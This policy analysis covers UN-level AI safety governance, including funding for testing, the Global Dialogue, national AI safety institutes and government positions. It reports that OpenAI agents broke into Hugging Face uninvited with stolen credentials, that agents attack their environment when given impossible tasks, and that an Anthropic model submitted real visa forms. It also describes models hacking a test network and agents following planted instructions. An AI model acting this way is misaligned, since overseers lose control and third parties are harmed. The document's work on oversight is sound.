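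Bogantes Zamora and Finlay give no cost estimate when they discuss the fund in their article. As a rough guess, bringing two people from each of 118 countries to New York next May, at $5,000 per person, would cost about $1.2 million, or 1% of the five institutes' combined budgets. About 170 countries took part in Geneva without such a fund. Many of them already have diplomats stationed in Geneva and New York, so the main benefit would probably be letting them send someone who understands the technology. That person could ask the panel better questions but still couldn't test a model back home.

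### Who should pay?

Many people would say that AI companies should fund AI safety, because they create the risk, profit from it, and have the money. The panel reportedly relied on Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which is about precaution. Principle 16 supports making the companies pay, since it says that polluters should in principle bear the cost of pollution.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of presenting corporate misbehaviour in its brief as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". They don't put this objection in terms of budgets, but if they are right, a publicly funded research programme would be partly a subsidy, with taxpayers paying to repair products that companies chose to build carelessly. Public money might also replace private money, because a developer that expects a government institute to look for dangerous behaviour has less reason to look for it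 first.

TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, has already asked OpenAI, the company responsible, for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing, along with complete records of what the agents had done. That is nearly as much as all five institutes receive in a year. But such payments depend on knowing who did the damage, and they compensate the victim rather than fund testing of the next model.

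The usual reply is that testers who depend on companies for their income will go easy on them, and there is good evidence for this from another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

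Smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI agent, because a second inspector can take the same reading. The problem is probably worse for AI, since an auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when experts disagree about what a good result looks like. In its preliminary report, the panel says that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

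The Gujarat experiment changed who picked the auditor and how the auditor was paid. This suggests that companies could pay for testing without controlling it. Drug and nuclear regulation in the United States already work this way. Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the businesses it regulates. Regulators funded by fees can still grow too close to an industry, but a company can't switch to another regulator after a bad result.

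A 0.1% levy on the $770 billion in projected capital spending would raise $770 million, more than six times the institutes' combined budgets. Only the United States could easily collect most of it. Other governments could charge companies for access to their markets. The EU does this with the largest online platforms, which pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok won a court case in 2025 over how the European Commission had set out its calculation method, but the court did not reject the principle of the fee.

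Insurers are another possible source. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that insurers funded Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships long before governments regulated them, and Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical devices in 1894. Insurers have a strong reason to want honest results, because they pay when the results are wrong. But this applies only to losses they have agreed to cover, and no insurer would cover an irreversible loss of control, so insurance is more promising for intrusions like the one at Hugging Face.

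A levy on companies makes most sense for testing and is harder to justify for everything else on the list. Research on training safer agents helps every developer, including those that paid nothing, so each company has a reason to spend too little on it and governments have a reason to add public money. Accepting any company money would be a mistake for the panel, because so much of its authority rests on its independence. Poorer countries are in the weakest position because they could not raise much from a levy of their own, so they will need help from richer governments or charities.

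More funding would not give testers the right to investigate AI companies, however, and even a government institute with double the budget could still need a company's permission. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, yet it still needed OpenAI's consent to investigate. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

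## How do the panel's findings reach the Global Dialogue on AI Governance?

The panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which is the only guaranteed route for its findings. Thematic briefs have no slot of their own. The September brief came out 13 days after the first Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary, so the summary could not draw on it.

### What the Dialogue can produce

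The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. It meets for at most two days a year, alongside another UN event. The UN General Assembly gave it seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, human rights, and how well different countries' rules fit together. The Assembly also tied the Dialogue to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides between countries, so discussions of safety share that limited time with computing power, skills and internet access.

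The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which is their own account of the discussion and is not binding. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, inspect a laboratory or demand records from a company.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have a harder job because they must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments would have to accept that text, unlike a summary, but it would still be only an input to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. An earlier draft of the founding resolution went further, providing for consultations on a separate AI governance resolution. Negotiators dropped this provision in July 2025, according to *Fourth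 revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

### Two days in Geneva

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, their summary reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance higher, at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

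The panel presented its preliminary report in a one-hour plenary session on the first morning, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It had published the report, which covers seven fields, only five days earlier, so many delegations can't have studied it closely before they arrived.

Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. The United Nations had grouped the Assembly's seven subjects into four thematic sessions, with loss of control split between two of them. It put safe AI systems in a session with the compatibility of national rules, and human oversight in a session on human rights.

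The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is an automatic transcript of the safety session, which lasted almost three hours. Panel members Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Qinghua Lu joined the two expert discussions, and fellow members Bengio and Ressa arrived partway through the session. But the format left little time for questions. Virginia Dignum, who later co-wrote the critique of the brief with Tucker and Ericson, moderated the first discussion and held each speaker to three minutes. Demirköz used hers to summarise the report's findings on fragmented governance, and had to leave half of the question she was asked until her closing minute.

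Several speakers asked for better incident reporting. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry warned that regulators may never hear about a failure in another country, and so may not learn from it before a similar one happens in their own. Latvia wanted countries' incident reports to be at least minimally compatible, and a speaker for an Indian research centre called for structured reporting. At the end, Bogantes Zamora included shared incident reporting in her key points, and Finlay listed it among the ways to make companies' safety claims verifiable. Participants also wrote their priorities on Post-it notes for the two of them to consider.

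On those same two days, OpenAI was dealing with the outage that its agents had caused. Delegates were discussing how to share warnings while only OpenAI knew of an important one, and no government at the Dialogue had a way to learn of it. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the Dialogue closed.

### Where governments agreed and differed

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

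1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
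4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four areas covers keeping control of AI agents, testing models before release or reporting incidents. The fourth comes closest, since it calls for compatible approaches and more coherence among existing initiatives, but it sets no standard for them to meet. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as bans on social scoring and on AI that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to build, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but the four areas contain no bans.

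A handful of speakers raised shared incident reporting in the safety session, one of four, and the idea had supporters from different regions. That is weak grounds for the co-chairs to claim that 163 delegations were converging on it, but it does not mean that governments opposed it. It is not yet known how many other countries would accept it.

The co-chairs observed "convergence", but governments' written statements do not always support this. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars compared some of those statements and concluded that countries are divided over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while a joint statement from the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights at all. Both accounts can be right, because a government may accept human rights in a general list without wanting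 to base AI rules on them.

The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". In the safety session, participants disagreed about how similar countries' rules should be. France wanted UN organisations to take a leading role in drawing up common safety standards, and an EU official wanted the same basic rules everywhere, as in aviation. Brazil, Australia and the Emirati adviser preferred different national systems that can work together. The adviser warned that a single standard could sink to the lowest common denominator.

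The legal scholars think universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce commitments. They found very little in the statements about a forum for keeping AI development from threatening peace or security. A Dialogue that focused on what is easiest to agree on could therefore help poorer countries but barely address the subject of the panel's brief.

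### From a finding to a national decision

The panel found, for example, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. If governments wanted to respond by setting up a joint reporting system through the UN, the proposal would have to pass several stages, and different people could block it at each one.

| Stage | Who decides | How the finding can stop there |
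|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Companies and outside researchers | A company keeps an incident secret, so the panel has nothing to assess |
| Brief or annual report | The panel's 40 members | They leave the finding out, or word it too vaguely for anyone to use |
| Discussion at the Dialogue | The co-chairs, who choose the topics | The finding appears only in a brief, and the co-chairs pick other subjects |
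| Co-chairs' summary | The same two people | They see too little support to call it a convergence |
| Common understandings | Governments, by agreement | Some governments object, and the rest settle for weaker wording |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact | The General Assembly | Governments welcome the text and ask nobody to act on it |
| National decision | Each government and legislature | Nobody provides a law, staff or money |

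Only the last stage, national legislation, can change what a company has to do. Because the brief is public, any parliament could also use it to write a reporting law without waiting for the Dialogue. This is quicker, but it works best for countries that already have experts who can read the brief critically. The Dialogue is more useful for things one country cannot do alone, such as agreeing on a reporting form that regulators in other countries will understand.

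The panel's findings are probably most weakly connected to the Dialogue in the negotiation of common understandings, which is supposed to produce an agreed text. Under the resolution, the co-chairs must take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders". That provision doesn't mention the panel's reports, and the Geneva summary predates the brief. The brief therefore has no formal place in the negotiation, though the new co-chairs can still use it.

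### Connecting scientists and diplomats

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay wrote in September that scientists and diplomats were working "on separate tracks, with no structured way to talk to one another". They want a formal channel to take the panel's evidence into the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027, but they don't specify its design. Finlay had sounded more satisfied in Geneva, describing evidence and deliberation as "designed to work together from the outset".

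In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij, who studies multilateral cooperation at New York University, describes the panel and the Dialogue as "linked by design" because the panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. The panel's co-chairs can also hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay therefore overstate the case when they write that there is no structure. But these meetings are occasional, and diplomats arguing over a paragraph in February have no set way to ask the panel whether the evidence supports it.

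It makes sense to keep some distance between the panel and the Dialogue. If diplomats could negotiate the panel's findings, they would be tempted to make concessions elsewhere in return for removing facts they disliked, much as governments removed figures from the IPCC's summary in Berlin in 2014. Scientists who helped draft a political compromise would also find it harder to report later that it had failed. And diplomats have to weigh matters that evidence can't settle, such as how much economic benefit a country should give up for a safer system.

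A channel can respect this if the two groups exchange questions and answers while each keeps control of its own text. The UN climate talks did something similar from 2013 to 2015. In a series of meetings called the structured expert dialogue, IPCC authors and other experts answered negotiators' questions about whether limiting warming to 2°C was enough. The resulting report warned that 2°C of warming would carry high risks for some regions and ecosystems. In December 2015 the Paris Agreement added the aim of pursuing efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Small island states had campaigned for this for years, so the scientific evidence wasn't the only reason for the change. But the dialogue gave negotiators usable evidence without anyone having to rewrite an IPCC report.

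Governments could send the panel written questions during the consultations, and the panel could publish its answers. Public answers would make it harder for a powerful country to pressure the scientists privately. The panel would also need to be free to say that the evidence is insufficient. The main practical obstacle is staff time, because the resolution asks the UN Secretariat to support both the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources".

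### A common baseline and cross-border trials

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also ask the UN to develop a common reference baseline for safety, which countries could adapt to their own circumstances. They would build it from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and technical standards. A country with three AI regulators could then start from the baseline instead of writing everything itself.

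Speakers in Geneva gave mixed evidence on how easy this would be. Japan's representative reported that officials had compared the G7 framework with one from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and had found many more similarities than gaps. But Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys described a failed attempt to use an AI model to match different rules. He said that in one international standard, transparency means a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means the company can produce evidence such as system logs. Two governments could sign the same sentence about transparency and require quite different work from engineers. A useful baseline would have to specify the required tests and records, and governments will find those harder to agree on than principles.

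Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want to ground the baseline in international human rights law. This would give it an established legal foundation but also bring in the disagreement the legal scholars found. A narrower baseline on testing and incident reports might be easier to adopt, but it would leave out harms such as surveillance that matter a great deal to its supporters.

Their article calls for independent tests before new systems are released and for the reporting of incidents "that arise after deployment". Taken literally, neither would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the intrusion in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. To cover such cases, the baseline would need to apply to development as well.

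In Geneva, Bogantes Zamora made a proposal closer to the subject of the brief, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". It includes the shared terms and compatible incident reports that Costa Rica wants before the next Dialogue, as well as comparable risk categories and safety tests in many languages. She also wanted AI agents to have verifiable identities, a record of who had delegated a task to them, and a reliable way to withdraw their permissions. With verifiable identities, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents were in its systems. Identities would help less against agents that use stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did, unless the systems they enter refuse any agent without an identity.

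Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest that small groups of countries run regulatory sandboxes together and share the results openly, as financial regulators do through the Global Financial Innovation Network. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely. This is the easiest of their proposals to start, since it needs only a few willing countries. Amandeep Gill had outlined the same idea in Geneva, as one of several "practical guideposts" that countries could choose to follow.

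A joint sandbox could show whether a safety test that satisfies one country's regulator also satisfies another's, and where the two regulators' paperwork conflicts. It is less suited to finding the behaviour that worries the panel, because companies usually use sandboxes to test products they hope to sell, not internal research models. An agent that can recognise a test might also behave well until the trial is over.

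### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors to the UN as its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

The brief is not on the Dialogue's agenda so far. The UN's page for the meeting, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists no topics yet and mentions only the panel's next annual report as a source of evidence. But according to a UN News story carried by Global Issues, both the annual reports and the thematic briefs inform the Dialogue. The resolution gives this some support, because it describes the annual report as "including thematic briefs". The panel could therefore repeat the brief's findings in its 2027 report and present them in New York. The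 co-chairs could also choose AI agents as a topic, and any government could raise the brief during the meeting.

De Mooij had already argued in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The schedule adds to the difficulty. If the panel publishes its first comprehensive report just before the meeting, as it did with the preliminary one, diplomats will negotiate through the winter and spring without it, then have about four months until the Assembly's review. During the winter and spring negotiations, the brief will be the panel's most detailed work on AI agents. If the co-chairs want agents among the priority areas, they have reason to invite the panel to discuss the brief with governments well before May.

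## What can national AI safety institutes do that the UN cannot?

A national AI safety institute can test an advanced AI model itself, sometimes before the company releases it. The UN's panel has to rely on what companies, researchers and governments have already found, and the Global Dialogue can only discuss those findings. But most institutes have access to unreleased models only because the developers have agreed to it.

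### What the institutes do

The UK set up the first institute in 2023, inside its science ministry. The AI Security Institute says it aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it has studied more than 30 leading systems. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test whether a model could help someone hack a network or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot block a release, and it does not certify systems as safe.

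The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Its budget suggests a much smaller staff, but in 2025 it found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

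Other institutes are organised differently. Singapore's is based at a university and pays particular attention to complete AI products, because the same model can behave differently once a company adds tools and instructions. France's institute coordinates existing state laboratories and agencies instead of replacing them.

### Access by consent or by law

British law does not require companies to give the UK institute their models before release. The American centre's access also began with voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Companies get free expert testing if they agree, and refusing would look bad. But when access is voluntary, the developer can also decide which model the testers see and how long they have to test it.

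The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly concern models on the European market, so the British institute can see some models before the EU can demand access to them. The British institute has no remedy, however, if a company refuses.

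Anyone can test an open model without permission. The American centre did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. People around the world could already download the model when the centre reported this.

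OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and none of these arrangements would clearly have covered it. A government could examine such models only if it had a right to inspect development or if a company offered access much earlier.

Institutes also keep a good deal secret, partly to protect companies' information and because a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding sensitive material such as data on chemical weapons. That is a sensible rule, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an institute withheld a detail because it was dangerous or because it embarrassed the developer.

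### What direct testing found in December 2026

On 1 December the UK institute published results from its hardest test of hacking ability so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier simulations, the institute did not plant a weak route for models to find, and the network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies.

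| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. It concludes that the result does not mean a user of the public version could break into a real company.

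The setup error matters because a network is protected partly by limiting what an intruder can reach at first. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same initial access, the error cannot explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but that doesn't mean it always would. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%.

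The AI Security Institute's tests show even more clearly how quickly models are improving. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, two models beat a better-defended network every time. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

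The panel could not have produced this result, because it has no laboratory. It could write its September brief only because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had published accounts of the intrusion.

However, the institute's test measured only capability, one of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio named when the brief came out. The institute had told the models to break in, so their success is little evidence of whether they would try it uninvited, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The panel could combine evidence about capability, goals and surroundings, which a single test of this kind cannot do.

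Between 10 and 13 November, the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI launched the model later that month, rating its cyber capability "Critical", and the institute published its results about two weeks after the launch. The British government could therefore know before the launch how the model had performed, while most other governments and the panel had to wait for the published results.

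Twelve runs of the test at the median price come to about $2,000, far less than the cost of five months' work by specialists. An institute with little money could repeat the test if the UK lent it the network and OpenAI gave it the model. If the UK published the network instead, developers might train their models on it and make the test useless.

### The international network

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and said the UK would become the network's coordinator.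 The new name drops "safety", and the members now focus on the science of measuring what AI can do.

National institutes have good reason to work on measurement together, because two of them can test the same model and get different scores. In the first joint exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, technical experts from three countries met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers the second exercise, and its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers the third.

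| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Singapore, the UK and the US | One open model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and exam questions in several languages | Small choices in running a test can affect the score, so testers need to record them |
| Published February 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Whether two open models kept to safety rules in ten languages | Safeguards held up unevenly across languages, and automated graders did not always agree with people |
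| Published July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Mostly lessons about how to run tests of agents, which was the main aim |

These modest exercises produced better methods that every later test can use, but they were not designed to find agents with misaligned goals. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, is also missing from the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises. The American centre remains a member of the network, and the network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document, so its absence from those lists does not mean it had stopped cooperating.

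That guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is the network's first statement of best practice. It advises outside evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before they start, choose tests that measure it, and check automatic grading against human judgement. The network's members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave, all of which bear directly on the panel's brief. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, the AI Security Institute said that its next guidance would pay particular attention to agents.

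### Countries outside the network

The network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting every EU country. No country from Latin America or the Middle East belongs to it, and Kenya is the only African member. India, which announced a safety institute in January 2025, is not a member either.

So is China, though its researchers do comparable work. In February 2025 several leading Chinese universities and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. It is a coalition without a single testing laboratory like the UK's. China also has a kind of compulsory access that the UK lacks. Companies must file a safety assessment with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and officials may test the service themselves. Much of that testing concerns political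 content, so it would show little about whether an agent can escape its test environment.

The network's members can study China's open models without its help, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's. They cannot study unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese institutions are not part of the joint exercises where members learn to produce comparable results. If a Chinese laboratory and the UK institute reported different findings about the same behaviour, they would have no established way to tell whether the models or the tests differed. China and the network's members do meet in the panel and the Dialogue.

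### The International AI Safety Report

They also take part in a scientific assessment that predates the panel. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared in February 2026, just before the AI summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contribute to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominate people to its advisory panel.

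The safety report is separate from the UN panel's work, although both summarise research, neither recommends policy and Bengio leads both. The safety report covers the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them. The UN panel, whose members the General Assembly appointed, must also assess AI's benefits and its effects on development. The safety report comes out in time for the AI summits, while the panel's annual report goes to the Dialogue. The UK institute provides the safety report's secretariat, and UN staff support the panel.

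The report has given useful early warning. At a session in New Delhi on 20 February, Bengio singled out agents that can work for long periods, use credentials and reach the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Less than five months later, OpenAI's agents did all three at Hugging Face.

The panel and the safety report draw on much of the same research and share a chair, so governments should not count agreement between them as two independent confirmations. Two institutes that tested the same model separately and reached the same conclusion would provide much better confirmation.

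### How the bodies compare

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has written about institutes only in cautious terms. Its preliminary report said that national and regional institutes "may help" countries that lack expertise. The closest the press release for the brief comes to the subject is Qinghua Lu's reference to "independent scrutiny" in other industries. Lu does not say who should provide it for AI.

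| Body | Powers | Access to AI models | Membership | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | Chooses what to assess, but cannot order or carry out tests | None of its own | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Annual reports and thematic briefs |
| The Global Dialogue | Discusses, and may agree on common understandings in 2027 | None | Open to all UN member states, companies and civil society | Co-chairs' summary |
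| National institutes | Test models and advise their governments; the EU's AI Office can also compel and fine | Usually by the developer's consent | One government each, except for the EU's | Test results, some of them unpublished |
| The network | None over its members or over companies | Only through its members | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance |

The bodies with the widest membership have no access to models, and those with the best access each answer to one government or, in the EU's case, one bloc. Connecting these bodies is more realistic than giving the UN its own laboratory. Developers would have little reason to trust a UN laboratory with unreleased models, and member states would probably argue over who could see the results.

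### Sending institutes' evidence to the panel

The simplest way for institutes to work with the panel is to give it their test results. This needs no treaty, and the panel could handle published results like any other research. The panel would also depend less on companies' accounts of their own failures.

The EU's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's, can already send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the Office may then evaluate the model. The UN panel cannot trigger an investigation this way, but it could publish the questions that existing research leaves open, and willing institutes could take them up. An obvious one is how often agents attack their environment when a task is impossible, since both OpenAI and the UK institute have seen this happen. If three institutes gave the same impossible tasks to different companies' models, the panel would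 learn far more than it can from separate accidents.

The evidence could still mislead if companies influence what institutes publish. Suppose that institutes test 20 models and find dangerous behaviour in five, but the developers of three of those five persuade the institutes to keep the results private. The panel would see 17 results, two of them bad, and might conclude that about 12% of models behave dangerously when the true figure is 25%. Any system that depends on developers' consent has this problem. Institutes could reduce it by announcing every test in advance, so that the panel could see when a result was missing.

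Readers could not check results given to the panel in confidence, and governments outside the network might suspect the panel of repeating what London or Washington wanted it to say. The panel would do better to cite only published results, even if this means waiting. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that an institute can publish an important finding, along with the conditions that weaken it, soon after a test.

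### Institutes as contact points for incidents

The other connection would be an office, named by each government, that companies and foreign governments can contact when an AI system causes trouble. Companies currently decide "how, when, and what to report" after such incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

A case at Anthropic shows why a named office would help. During tests in May and August 2026, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that none went through and that Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. An American company can presumably find the right person in Washington. If the model had found another country's form, Anthropic might not have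 known whom to call, and the official who answered might not have understood the problem.

National institutes are well suited to handle incident reports because their staff can judge whether a report is serious and try to reproduce the behaviour. Institutes also discover incidents themselves. GovAI lists government evaluators among the few sources from which the public has learned of recent incidents.

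But companies might show less to an institute that depends on their consent if it also receives reports that could lead to a fine. A government could have its institute analyse incidents and another office enforce the law, as American aviation does with NASA. The EU gives both jobs to the AI Office, which can combine them because its access doesn't depend on companies' goodwill.

The United States may not choose its AI safety institute to handle incident reports. In October a new White House task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. NIST, the institute's parent agency, joined two security agencies in publishing voluntary advice on handling incidents during training. A defence official may be able to act quickly, but some governments would hesitate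 to send one sensitive reports. The UN's panel and Dialogue also deal only with non-military AI.

Most countries have no AI safety institute to name as a contact. They could name their national computer emergency team, which already exchanges warnings with teams abroad and has someone on call at night. The network of institutes could connect its members within weeks, since their staff know one another from the joint tests. The other 158 countries would need an up-to-date list of contacts, which the UN is better placed to maintain than any one institute.

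## Which governments are willing to coordinate, and what holds others back?

Most governments that have taken a public position favour some form of international coordination on AI safety. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes global rules but has agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. These positions commit governments to very different things. Voting for a scientific panel requires almost no sacrifice from a country, while limiting the training of new models could require a large one.

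### The vote on the panel

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, but the United States requested a vote on the appointment of its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, for reasons that could range from unstated disagreement to a delegate's absence.

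The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so her objection makes more sense as a warning about where the UN's work might lead.

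Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Russia's nominee, who it said manages a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

American allies in Europe and Asia, Russia and China all voted for the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Governments wanted different things from it. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Critics were still asking for this in July. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI.

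### The Security Council meeting

France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene ministers on 23 September to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. In February, the United States had told the UN to stick to subjects such as peace and security. France argued that AI was one of those subjects because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

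That did not persuade the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits.

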